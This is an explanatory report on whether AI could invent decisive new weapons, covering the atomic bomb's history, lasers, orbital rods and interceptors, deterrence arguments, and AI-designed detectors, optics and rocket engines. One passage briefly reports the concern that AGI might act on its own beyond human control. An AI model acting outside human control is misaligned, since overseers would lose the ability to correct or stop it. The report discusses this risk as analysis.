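# Could AI Invent New Weapons? Lasers, Microwaves, Orbital Strike and the Limits on Them

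## What would count as a new weapon invented by AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work normally requiring human thought, such as writing programs, proving theorems or designing molecules. Armed forces already use it to sort surveillance images and steer drones. Some analysts think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, could discover or design new kinds of weapons. The research institute RAND calls the extreme case a "wonder weapon", a new capability that gives its first owner a decisive military advantage. High-energy lasers and weapons in orbit are common examples in these discussions.

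The word "invent" covers at least four achievements. First, somebody discovers a physical effect, which is a previously unknown behaviour of matter or energy. Second, somebody conceives a weapon that uses the effect, recognising that it could do damage and roughly estimating what that would take. Third, engineers produce a design detailed enough for a workshop to build a working device. Fourth, a state builds the weapon in quantity and fields it, which means issuing it to ordinary military units rather than only demonstrating it in a test. A few good physicists with a modest laboratory can sometimes manage the first two steps. The last one takes factories, materials, money and trained crews, which even an AI that is very good at thinking does not automatically have.

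### From fission to the atomic bomb

The atomic bomb went through all four steps in under seven years. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Germany, got a result with uranium that they could not explain. Over the Christmas holiday the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, which physicists had previously thought impossible, according to the American Physical Society's *December 1938*. This splitting, called nuclear fission, was the new effect.

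Physicists began thinking about a weapon within weeks, but the idea came more readily to some than to others. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's early history of the project, records immediate interest in military uses in January 1939, but says American-born nuclear physicists were so unused to putting their science to military purposes that they hardly knew what to do. A small group of foreign-born physicists around Leo Szilard made most of the early effort. In August 1939 Szilard enlisted Albert Einstein, who wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that research on chain reactions, in which each splitting nucleus sets off others, might lead to powerful bombs.

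That was still a suspicion. Frisch and Rudolf Peierls did the calculations at Birmingham in March 1940, in a paper that the National Archives' *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* describes as stating the case for a feasible bomb using the rare isotope uranium-235. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), a check of the physics, found their analysis fundamentally sound but their estimate of the critical mass (the least material that will sustain a chain reaction) far too low, which made the bomb look easier to build than it was. They had a correct concept but nothing close to a design. The memorandum still helped to bring about a British committee of inquiry, the MAUD Committee. According to the Department of Energy's *Early Government Support (1939-1942)*, the committee's report strengthened the case of the American scientists who wanted a faster programme. Roosevelt gave a tentative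 go-ahead in January 1942, the month after Pearl Harbor.

At that point nobody had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's group did so in Chicago on December 2, 1942, almost eleven months after the president's approval, according to the dates in the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*. Design and construction then went on at the same time. The Army set up a laboratory at Los Alamos to design the bomb, plants at Oak Ridge to separate uranium-235 by three processes, and three reactors at Hanford to make plutonium, an element that chemists had discovered only in February 1941. The single concept led to two quite different designs, one for each material. Los Alamos tested the plutonium bomb on July 16, 1945. The United States dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima on August 6 and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later. The project employed more than 130,000 people,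 according to the National Park Service.

Hiroshima came 80 months after the discovery of fission. Frisch and Peierls took about 15 of those months to reach a quantitative concept, Roosevelt's approval came 22 months later, and design and building took the remaining 43. A cleverer physicist in 1939 might have shortened the first 15 months. Better theory might also have shortened the last 43, since running three separation processes at once was partly a hedge against not knowing which would work, but the plants would still have had to be built. This is only one case, and few governments have ever spent as heavily on a weapon as the wartime United States did on this one, so 43 months is probably nearer the fast end of the range than the middle.

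### New classes and better weapons

A weapon class is a group of weapons that do damage in the same way, such as explosives, lasers or microwaves. The atomic bomb began a new class. An AI system that finds a more energetic explosive, or a missile body with less drag, has improved a weapon in an existing class. When people talk about AI and weapons design, they mostly mean this kind of improvement.

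An improved weapon can matter more than a new kind of weapon, however. In January 1950 President Truman ordered faster work on the thermonuclear bomb, which draws much of its energy from fusing light nuclei. On a strict reading it was a stronger member of an existing class, because it does damage by nuclear explosion, as the bombs of 1945 did, yet it changed military planning enormously. The first weapon of a new class, meanwhile, may be weak. Whether AI could open a new class of weapon is therefore a separate question from whether it could upset a military balance.

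People conceived lasers, microwave weapons, orbital rods and orbital interceptors decades ago, before any AI could have done so. AI cannot originate these ideas, but it might improve the weapons or turn a concept that engineers have not yet made work into a practical weapon. If AI helped produce a laser cannon or a "rod from God", its contribution would be to the third and fourth steps, design and fielding.

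### Directed energy

A directed-energy weapon does damage with a beam of light, microwaves or particles instead of a projectile. Most of the money goes to high-energy lasers, which damage a target by heating it, and high-power microwave weapons, which disable electronics with intense pulses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a laser puts a narrow beam on one target, while microwaves can affect a wider area and may suit defence against a swarm of drones. Electrically powered lasers are attractive because each shot costs about as much as the electricity it uses, and the weapon can keep firing as long as it has power.

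*Department of Defense Directed Energy Weapons* (Sayler, DiMascio and colleagues, 2024) dates American research to the 1960s and the first operational US weapon to 2014, aboard the USS *Ponce*. The United States therefore took about half a century to get from early research to a first weapon in service, compared with less than seven years for fission. Over those decades, according to experts the report cites, the Pentagon spent billions of dollars on programmes that never matured and that it eventually cancelled. Russian research also began in the 1960s, and Chinese research no later than the 1980s.

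Reports about lasers nearly always give their strength in kilowatts, a unit of power. Power is the rate at which energy flows, and one watt is one joule of energy per second. A kilowatt is a thousand watts, and a megawatt is a million. An electric kettle draws two or three kilowatts. A 100-kilowatt laser beam that stays on a target for five seconds delivers at most 500,000 joules, about the energy in 120 grams of TNT. To match a kilogram of TNT, it would need some 42 seconds. Such a beam delivers little energy compared with explosives, and it does harm only because the laser concentrates that energy on a small spot.

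The number of kilowatts therefore says little until one also knows the dwell time, which is how long the beam must stay on one spot to do damage. A one-megawatt beam delivers in half a second what a 100-kilowatt beam delivers in five. That matters a great deal against something fast. The Congressional Research Service reports a rough scale that some analysts use:

| Laser power | Targets it might engage |
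|---|---|
| About 100 kilowatts | Drones, small boats, rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds |
| About 300 kilowatts | Also cruise missiles that fly across the beam instead of towards the laser |
| About 1 megawatt | Possibly ballistic missiles and hypersonic weapons |

There is no consensus on these levels. Two years earlier, Sayler and colleagues, working from Pentagon briefing documents, placed small boats in the 300-kilowatt group, so the scale can be trusted to within a factor of two or three at best.

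### Kinetic bombardment

Kinetic bombardment means striking the ground from orbit with a projectile that carries no explosive. The weapon is usually imagined as a satellite carrying tungsten rods, each about the size of a telephone pole. A rocket motor slows a rod so that it falls out of orbit and hits the target at several times the speed of sound. All the damage comes from the rod's motion. Jerry Pournelle thought of the scheme in the 1950s while doing operations research at Boeing, before he became a science-fiction writer. The US Air Force included a version called "hypervelocity rod bundles" among its future concepts in 2003.

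*Space Weapons*, a RAND study for the Air Force (Preston, Johnson and colleagues, 2002), usefully divides space weapons into two classes. One is directed-energy weapons. Every other kind it covers works by delivering mass to the target, with either the mass's speed or a conventional explosive doing the damage. Under this division, a tungsten rod launched from orbit is in the same class as a cannonball or an arrow, despite its exotic launching point.

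### Space-based interceptors

A space-based interceptor also does its damage by impact. It is a satellite that carries a small rocket meant to collide with a missile in flight. Designers want to hit the missile in its boost phase, when its engines are still burning, which for a long-range missile is the first three to five minutes of flight. The bright exhaust makes the missile easy to see then, and it has not yet released its warheads or the decoys that make them hard to pick out.

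The US Air Force started a programme to do this in 1961 under the name BAMBI. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) trace the idea from BAMBI through Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s scheme for interceptors that could spot launches for themselves, to Golden Dome, the missile defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025. They think the interceptors are a poor investment, but their history also shows how far a concept can get ahead of a design. Most studies of Brilliant Pebbles assumed an interceptor that could add 6 kilometres per second to its speed. When Boeing began work on the problem in 1987, existing technology would have given it 1 kilometre per second, with hopes of 2 in a later prototype. If AI can help here, it is by narrowing gaps like that one.

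### Why a satellite cannot wait above its target

Rods and interceptors share a difficulty, which is that a satellite in low orbit cannot stay over one place. It stays up because it moves sideways so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as quickly as it falls. If it stopped, it would drop. At an altitude of 500 kilometres it must travel at 7.6 kilometres per second, according to *24 Space-Based Missile Defense Satellites Cannot Defend Against ICBMs* (Wright, 2018), an analysis for the Union of Concerned Scientists. One lap at that height is about 43,000 kilometres and takes about 95 minutes; somewhat lower orbits take closer to 90. The Earth turns in the meantime, so on its next lap the satellite crosses the equator some 2,600 kilometres further west. It may not pass over the same town again for many hours.

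A satellite can stay above the same point on the ground only if it orbits about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where it goes round once a day. A rocket or a rod launched from there would take hours to arrive, too late to hit a missile whose engines burn for a few minutes. Only an interceptor in low orbit can arrive in time, but in low orbit it is always moving relative to the ground. Wright works through a case in which the interceptor can reach about 800 kilometres while a long-range missile is boosting. A satellite crosses a circle of that radius in about three and a half minutes, and another must then be arriving to take its place.

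The absentee ratio is the number of satellites that must be in orbit for one to be in reach of a target at any moment. The rest are "absent", over an ocean or the wrong continent. The ratio depends largely on how long the attacker or defender can wait. Preston and colleagues put it at about six for rods in high orbits, if a delay of two to three hours between the order and the impact is acceptable. For missile defence, they expected dozens of weapons in orbit for each one within reach. Wright's figure for interception during the boost phase is 300 to 400 satellites to keep one or two over a launch site. A faster interceptor lowers the ratio because it can cover more distance in the same few minutes.

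## Why do some analysts expect AI to produce decisive new weapons?

Analysts who expect AI to produce decisive new weapons rarely start from a particular weapon. They start from the pace of research. If AI speeds up science and engineering in general, they reason, it will speed up military science too, and the state with the best AI will soon have weapons that nobody else can match. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

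1. AI becomes able to do scientific and engineering research.
2. With AI doing the work, research goes many times faster than before.
3. Some of the results are new weapons, or much better versions of old ones.
4. The leading state fields them before its rivals can match or counter them.
5. The resulting lead is decisive, even against rivals with nuclear weapons.

Strategists call the end point a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that no rival could stop the leader from getting its way. This conclusion depends on all five premises, so it is less certain than any one of them. For illustration, if each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be about one in three. AI already does original research in mathematics and computing, so analysts now disagree mostly about speed, fielding and the size of the lead.

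In RAND's version of the argument, AGI might suddenly give one state a "wonder weapon". This is one of five problems that Mitre (2025) described to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025, in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, and that he and his colleague Joel Predd had set out in a paper a month earlier. AGI might also shift the balance of power more broadly by changing what makes armies and economies strong. It might help people without expertise make dangerous weapons, or act on its own, beyond human control. The race to build AGI might itself make war more likely.

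Mitre's only example of a wonder weapon is a cyber capability that would find and exploit weaknesses in an enemy's defences so well that the enemy could not strike back in kind. He asks what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as today's top 1%. The example suits the argument because software needs no factory, so a finished design is already close to a usable weapon. The fourth step is much longer for a laser or an orbital interceptor.

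Mitre also raises a serious doubt about his own first problem. He says military history suggests that adopting a new technology well matters more than making the breakthrough first. He makes this point about broad shifts in power, but it applies equally to wonder weapons.

### How much faster research might go

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, makes the boldest claims about speed. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers. He expects them to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to a twentieth-century army going from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth aircraft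 and precision weapons soon after.

*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a narrower scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. Between 2030 and 2040, the field would then make a century's progress at the old rate, reaching the level planners had expected around 2130. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles, and their value depends on being hard to find. In this scenario, before the twelfth submarine first went to sea, research on undersea sensing would be fifty years beyond the level once expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

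The factor of ten is an assumption. Pruet and colleagues say nobody has a sound way to project the real figure, and they report a very wide range of opinion. Microsoft's chief executive has spoken of compressing 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, also a tenfold speed-up. The researchers Kapoor and Narayanan have warned that AI could slow science if good predictions let people keep using flawed theories for longer. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues thought the evidence for a substantial speed-up was growing, but they found very few measurements of it.

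Their stronger argument is that governments may get a research tool whose development cost is comparable to their own defence research budgets, without having paid for most of it. The Pentagon's budget for research, development and testing was about $140 billion in 2025, while private investment in American AI companies passed $100 billion in 2024. This makes it more plausible that AI will reach military laboratories. How much time it will save there is still unclear, since testing and manufacture may speed up much less than thinking does.

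### The weapons they name

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the fullest list of weapons that advanced AI might produce, which it calls "superweapons". It sorts them by their effect on nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that keeps nuclear states from attacking one another. Some would let a state subdue its rivals while leaving deterrence intact. Examples include a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, exotic electromagnetic-pulse devices and next-generation drones. Others would undo deterrence and give one state a "strategic monopoly". These include sensors that make the ocean "transparent" and so expose missile submarines, AI that pinpoints mobile launchers on land, and a missile defence that removes an enemy's ability to strike back. The list ends with weapons that nobody can yet foresee.

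Each item gets a phrase or a sentence, with no ranges, energies or costs. Aschenbrenner's examples are more vivid but no more exact. He imagines mouse-sized drones slipping through a country to sabotage its nuclear forces, robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, and weapons of mass destruction a thousand times as powerful as existing ones. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* instead suggests that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. If so, a state would not need new kinds of weapons, because it could afford far more of the existing ones.

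| Work | Weapons or effects it names | Premise it relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Mitre | A cyberattack that prevents retaliation in kind | Fielding before rivals can answer |
| Aschenbrenner | Hacking, robot armies, tiny drones, submarine detection, missile defence, new weapons of mass destruction | Speed of research |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Cyberweapons, electromagnetic-pulse devices, drones, detection of submarines and launchers, deception, missile defence | Decisive weapons among the results |
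| Pruet and colleagues | Submarine detection, stealth coatings, code-breaking, longer-lasting drones | Speed of research |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Cheap hardware in large quantities | Fielding before rivals can answer |

Pruet and colleagues come closest to describing a mechanism. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. Detectors made from superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, can pick up very small disturbances, but they must be kept extremely cold, which makes them awkward to use at sea. A superconductor that worked at higher temperatures would make large networks of such detectors more practical. Researchers are using AI to look for one and to separate a submarine's faint signal from background noise. As of February 2026, nobody had confirmed a breakthrough in these materials.

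Most of these items are improvements within existing weapon classes. Lasers and orbital interceptors fall under missile defence, and electromagnetic-pulse devices are closely related to high-power microwave weapons, but tungsten rods are not on the list. So even if the general argument is right, it gives little reason to expect AI to transform laser, microwave and orbital weapons in particular.

The lack of detail does not defeat the argument, because nobody could have given an engineering description of the atomic bomb in 1933 either. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic power as "moonshine" that year, and that Leo Szilard read his remarks the next day and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. This history is a reason not to call a weapon impossible, but it doesn't help anyone judge which of the many sketched ideas a later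 discovery will make workable. Szilard knew of no material that would sustain his reaction, and physicists did not discover fission for another five years.

### Fielding the weapons before rivals can answer

Much of the sceptics' case appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In it, the political scientist James Fearon asks what would happen if AGI came up with a brilliant way to make drone swarms work. People would still have to set up factories and production processes, and settle many small questions. The armed forces would then face thousands more decisions before they could use the swarms in battle. The people making those decisions have different goals and different information, and they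 have reasons to withhold some of what they know. Fearon argues that more intelligence cannot remove these obstacles, because they come from getting large numbers of people to act together.

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made the same point to Pruet and colleagues with a joke about a feast: if "your jaw is wired shut, you can't eat." Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the 2025 collection, assumes that major economies and armed forces would take more than a few years to adopt AGI widely once it arrived. RAND's advice to the US military has also been more about use than invention. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends looking for ways to use AI in large numbers of weapons, in deception, in protection against cyberattack and in mission command, which leaves junior commanders free to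 decide how to carry out their orders.

Aschenbrenner grants that there will be "many frictions", but thinks a military advantage could be decisive even without any godlike invention. He expects that robots would also do the factory work and that the leading economy might grow by tens of percent a year. An essay in Small Wars Journal replies, more modestly, that industry can produce weapons in huge numbers without AGI. Ukraine makes eight million drones a year with an economy 1/125 the size of America's, and the author thinks a mobilised United States could make hundreds of millions.

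The Ukrainian figure is good evidence that a country at war can quickly expand production of small, familiar machines. It is much weaker evidence that a country could do the same with high-energy lasers or satellites that carry rockets, which need specialised parts and far more testing. The reply also shifts the argument from invention to quantity, because if hundreds of millions of ordinary drones would be decisive, AI need not have invented anything.

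Another difficulty is that rivals may soon have AI that is nearly as good. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection as Fearon, thinks leading AI companies are far from able to stop a sophisticated state from stealing their work. He therefore expects other states to stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by their computing power. Neil Thompson, whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, imagines AI-made discoveries appearing all over the world, in places that have not produced them before. That would upset the balance of power without necessarily giving one state the advantage.

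Aschenbrenner also worries about theft, which is one of his main reasons for wanting much tighter security at American laboratories. But he argues that a short lead may be enough even if the technology spreads. If AI systems rapidly improve their successors, the same few months could separate AI at about the human level from AI far above it, and the leader could use superhuman hacking before it had built any new hardware. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) treats a similar question about economic power as open. It offers a way to distinguish temporary gains from self-reinforcing leads, and allows that AGI might differ from earlier technologies in ways that make an early lead last.

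Aschenbrenner's reply is strongest for cyberweapons. A state six months ahead in AI could copy an attack program as often as it liked, but six months is a short time to build and launch a constellation of interceptors.

### Would the lead be decisive?

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce an equally large military advantage.

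The comparison shows that a state can win overwhelmingly without a new class of weapon. The coalition's advantages included guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights. But its forces already had that equipment and knew how to use it, so the war is evidence for the value of a lead in fielded weapons. A lead in research is worth less until a state builds the resulting weapons and issues them to its forces. The comparison is also limited because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

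Fearon's objection centres on that last difference. A state with well-protected nuclear weapons can reliably destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its armed forces, so even a weak nuclear state is very dangerous to invade. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon argues that AGI could change this only by enabling either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

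A disarming first strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Suppose there are 200 targets and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. If the chance for each target were 99.9%, the chance of destroying them all would be 82%. But an attacker could hardly know which figure was true, because it cannot rehearse the attack on the real targets. Fearon gives no such calculation, but his argument depends on this kind of uncertainty, since the attacker would have no way to test a plan with thousands of steps that must all work the first time.

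He regards perfect missile defence as harder still. An attacker can add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver weapons another way. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, appears to be partly a response to American missile defences. Aschenbrenner says defenders stopped 99% of the 300 missiles in an Iranian attack on Israel. That is a great success against conventional warheads, but if the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the three that got through could have destroyed three cities.

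The proponents' best reply is that a state with much weaker AI might be unable to build the countermeasures in time, as the Foundation for American Innovation argues. Fearon accepts that some improvement in first strikes is possible, and that time lags could matter a good deal in a conventional war. But some of the countermeasures are old and cheap. A state doesn't need AGI to build more decoys, disperse its launchers and disconnect its nuclear command computers from outside networks. The attacker would also have to destroy nearly all of the state's warheads, because a few surviving ones are enough to threaten retaliation. The sceptics therefore have the stronger argument on nuclear deterrence, at least for states that take care of their forces.

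Fearon expects that better targeting and cyberattack could help a state take or hold territory against a non-nuclear opponent, or win marginal territory from a nuclear one. He cites Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He sees no point in debating what could stop an AGI that can do anything the laws of physics permit. Someone can always answer a proposed defence by imagining another power, even mind control, and no evidence could then count against the claim.

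### Sabotage and attack by rivals

A state that believed a rival could build a decisive weapon with AI might act before the weapon existed. Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks on model training to missile strikes on data centres. They expect states to sabotage any bid for dominance, and they call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Their paper has the longest list of superweapons, but it also gives a strong reason to doubt that rivals would let any state develop them.

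A simple calculation shows when a weaker state would have a motive to attack. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance that its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, and *L* the loss it would then suffer. Let *q* be the chance that an attack would prevent this, and *C* the loss it would suffer by attacking, including from retaliation. An attack looks worthwhile if *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *C*. Suppose *C* is 10% of *L* and an attack has a 40% chance of success. If the government puts *p* at 50%, the left side is 20% of *L*, so it has reason to attack. It does not if it puts *p* at 20%, because the left side is then only 8% of *L*.

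The premises are therefore in tension, because the more decisive and sudden the expected advantage, the more reason rivals have to interrupt the work. Pruet and colleagues draw the same distinction in words, arguing that a state that is behind has little to gain by attacking if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, but a much stronger motive if they arrive abruptly. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a similar result for the United States and China with a more formal model. In a single round, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better for itself by sabotaging the other, and adding wonder weapons makes matters worse. Such a model shows what would follow if wonder weapons were possible, but it is not evidence that they are.

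Aschenbrenner relies on a large lead and tight security. He thinks an arms-control agreement would collapse because either side could break away too easily and gain too much by doing so. Mueller describes several ways to make an attack less attractive: protecting and hiding the facilities, threatening retaliation, and reassuring the rival or sharing technology with it. He adds that China might not want to attack. Its leaders could wait for American companies to do the expensive pioneering work, then copy the results and count on using them better.

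Governments act on their beliefs, which may be wrong. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to an imagined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. If they were wrong, better information might not arrive in time to correct them. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* accepts that a wonder weapon is possible, but suggests that people would probably recognise superintelligence only gradually. Sarah Kreps, in the 2025 collection, regards this period of uncertainty as the main danger and would shorten it by moving quickly and openly. Brundage thinks haste is itself dangerous, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety.

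Some of RAND's later work is about how to plan under this uncertainty. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, urge the government to prepare for disruption whether or not it expects AI to advance quickly. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, go further and reject an all-out race to be first. They would put the effort into making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing counters to an adversary's AI-enabled forces, which would be useful even if no wonder weapon appeared.

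## What has AI designed or discovered that bears on weapons?

Forecasts of AI-made weapons assume that AI will be good at designing physical things. By late 2026, researchers and companies had published enough finished work to test that assumption, though little of it concerned weapons directly. The cases differ mainly in how far each design got. Some designs have only scored well in simulation, while engineers have built and tested others. A few results were mathematics or software and did not need to be physically built.

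People use the term AI for two kinds of tool in this work. An optimiser repeatedly adjusts the numbers that describe a device until a calculated score stops improving. An agent built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, can read papers, write code and run engineering software. Optimisers have produced much of the best-known hardware, and language models have been strongest at entirely digital work.

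### Designs that exist only in simulation

The LIGO observatory detects gravitational waves, ripples in space-time from events such as colliding black holes. Each of its two detectors sends laser light down a pair of four-kilometre arms and compares the light that returns. A passing wave changes the length of an arm by less than the width of a proton. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used an optimiser called Urania to search for a more sensitive arrangement of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters (partly reflecting mirrors that divide a beam). The benchmark was Voyager, a proposed next-generation version of LIGO, and the new designs had to stay within similar limits on size, mirror weight and laser power.

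Ten optical elements can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, each with its own settings, which is far too many layouts to try one by one. Krenn and colleagues instead used a mathematical model of a grid full of mirrors and beam splitters. Making a mirror in the grid perfectly transparent has the same effect as removing it, so the optimiser could change the whole layout by gradually adjusting the settings. The largest grid had 463 of them. Urania started from thousands of sets of values, many of them random, and ran 1,000 optimisations at a time. It kept the better designs and removed parts that made no difference. The search used about 1.5 million processor-hours, or some 170 years on a single processor. To reduce the computing time, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, trained neural networks to stand in for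 the slow simulator.

More than 50 layouts beat Voyager in simulation, even after the researchers had tuned Voyager's settings for each task. The best design for studying the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager, so it could detect such events 4.1 times as far away. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, it would cover about 69 times as much space. *Generative Optical Design*, a later status page from Caltech Experimental Gravity, puts the gain in volume nearer 50 times.

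The team checked the designs with Finesse, a simulation program that specialists in these detectors use. They ran into two problems that are likely to recur wherever people design hardware this way. When they scored the designs at too few frequencies, Urania produced designs with narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies, which raised the score without making a good instrument. Later, the simplified versions of the best designs had far too much noise from heat in the mirror coatings, so the researchers had to lengthen some of the light paths and run the optimiser again. The score still omits several real disturbances, including heat-driven motion in the mirrors' suspensions and alignment errors. Caltech Experimental Gravity acknowledges that nobody has built any of the designs.

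The physics in these designs is mostly not new. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Adhikari says his team needed months to understand one design, which sends the light round an extra three-kilometre ring before measuring it. The ring probably relies on a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had pursued in an experiment. He thinks the design would have made LIGO 10 or 15% more sensitive from the start. That gain is modest beside the simulated gains for specialised detectors, but thousands of people had thought about LIGO for 40 years without finding the design.

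Krenn and colleagues name three conditions for this kind of search to work: a very large number of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a clearly defined objective. Some weapon components meet all three, such as the optics that focus a laser or the shape of a missile's body. A complete weapon usually does not, because its value depends on weather, maintenance and what the enemy does, which nobody can simulate reliably.

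Language-model agents have so far had less success at this sort of design. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 combinations of model and agent software on 26 engineering tasks, mostly involving small optical devices and circuits. In 16 tasks the agent had to produce its own design from a specification, and in the other ten it tried to reproduce a device from a published paper. The agents had about two hours and a limited number of trial evaluations. A separate program then rebuilt each final design in simulation, checked it against rules for manufacture and safe operation, and measured how well it worked.

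| Model | Valid designs in the 16 open-ended tasks | Open-ended tasks where the design met its targets | All 26 tasks where the design met its targets | Cost of running the model, per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16 | 2 | 5 | About $37 |
| Opus 5.5 | 15 | 2 | 5 | About $11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14 | 2 | 5 | About $5 |

The leading models could nearly always produce a design that obeyed the rules, but it seldom worked well enough. One task was to separate four colours of light with tiny rings tuned by electric heaters. Better separation can use more power or disturb the neighbouring channel, so the agent had to balance several physical effects. Weapons engineers face similar trade-offs among many more effects.

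These scores probably understate what the models could do with more time. When Momeni and colleagues gave one of the weaker models four hours instead of two, and more trial evaluations, it produced six valid designs instead of three. Some of the targets may also be very hard for anyone to meet. The experts who wrote each open-ended task showed it was solvable by producing a valid design, but that design didn't have to meet every target.

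### Designs that people have built and tested

A laboratory experiment has confirmed one of the computer-generated ideas from Krenn's group. It concerned entanglement, in which two particles share a single quantum state even when far apart. In the early 1990s Anton Zeilinger and his colleagues proposed a way to entangle two particles that had never interacted. Krenn's team used an optimiser called PyTheus to search for the best way to do the same thing. They represented all possible experiments of a certain size as a network of points and lines, then had the program adjust the network until its calculated output matched the state they wanted.

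The program's design was simpler than Zeilinger's arrangement and looked nothing like it. According to Quanta Magazine, Krenn was convinced that it must be wrong until a separate mathematical analysis showed that it should work. In December 2024 a team under Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that they had built the experiment and that it worked. This is much stronger evidence than the gravitational-wave designs, because a different group confirmed the program's unexpected design with real equipment.

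PyTheus had used physics from a neighbouring field, the study of interference between several photons. An earlier program, which Krenn began in 2014, did something similar. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that it produced a quantum-optics result people had thought impossible, and that his team later realised it was using something close to an older experiment by Mandel in far more complex systems. So these programs have been good at finding uses for known physics that specialists had overlooked. That could matter for weapons too, because no engineer has read all of the large literature on lasers, radar and propulsion.

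Optical engineers have taken computer-generated designs further into manufacture. In inverse design, an engineer specifies the light that enters a component and the light that should leave it, and an optimiser looks for a shape that turns one into the other. *Inverse design for scalable photonic systems* (Schul, Mason and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the size of the search with a cube of material two thousandths of a millimetre across, divided into one million blocks, each 20 nanometres wide. If each block can be solid or empty, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible shapes.

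The method works because two simulations show how a small change to each of those blocks would affect the result. One simulation sends light through the component in the normal direction, and the other sends the desired output backwards. Testing the blocks separately would take about a million simulations. The optimiser adjusts all the blocks slightly in the direction that improves the score and repeats the process, typically several hundred times.

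Early designs often contained details too fine for a commercial chip factory to make, and small manufacturing errors could spoil them. Engineers then added the factory's rules and models of its errors to the optimisation. In one study described by Schul and colleagues, 87% of the designs satisfied the factory's rules when the optimiser began from a shape already known to work, compared with 13% under the usual method. Google made a component that separates four wavelengths of light and found that it performed consistently across 34 chips.

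These components guide weak signals, so the nearest military uses are probably in sensors and communications. High-energy laser optics have to survive tens or hundreds of kilowatts. An optimiser could work on them in the same way, but its simulator would also have to calculate how the parts heat up, bend and crack.

Rocket engines are closer to weapons, but the evidence for them comes mostly from the company that sells the software. LEAP 71's program Noyron generates complete engines for 3D printing. The company describes it as an attempt to encode the whole engineering process in a model that can work without people, so it is more like an automated engineering handbook than a chatbot. LEAP 71 says a new version of an engine takes minutes to generate. AEL, which operates a test site, provides some outside confirmation. Its *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* reports a long burn there at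 5 kilonewtons of thrust, enough to hold up about half a tonne.

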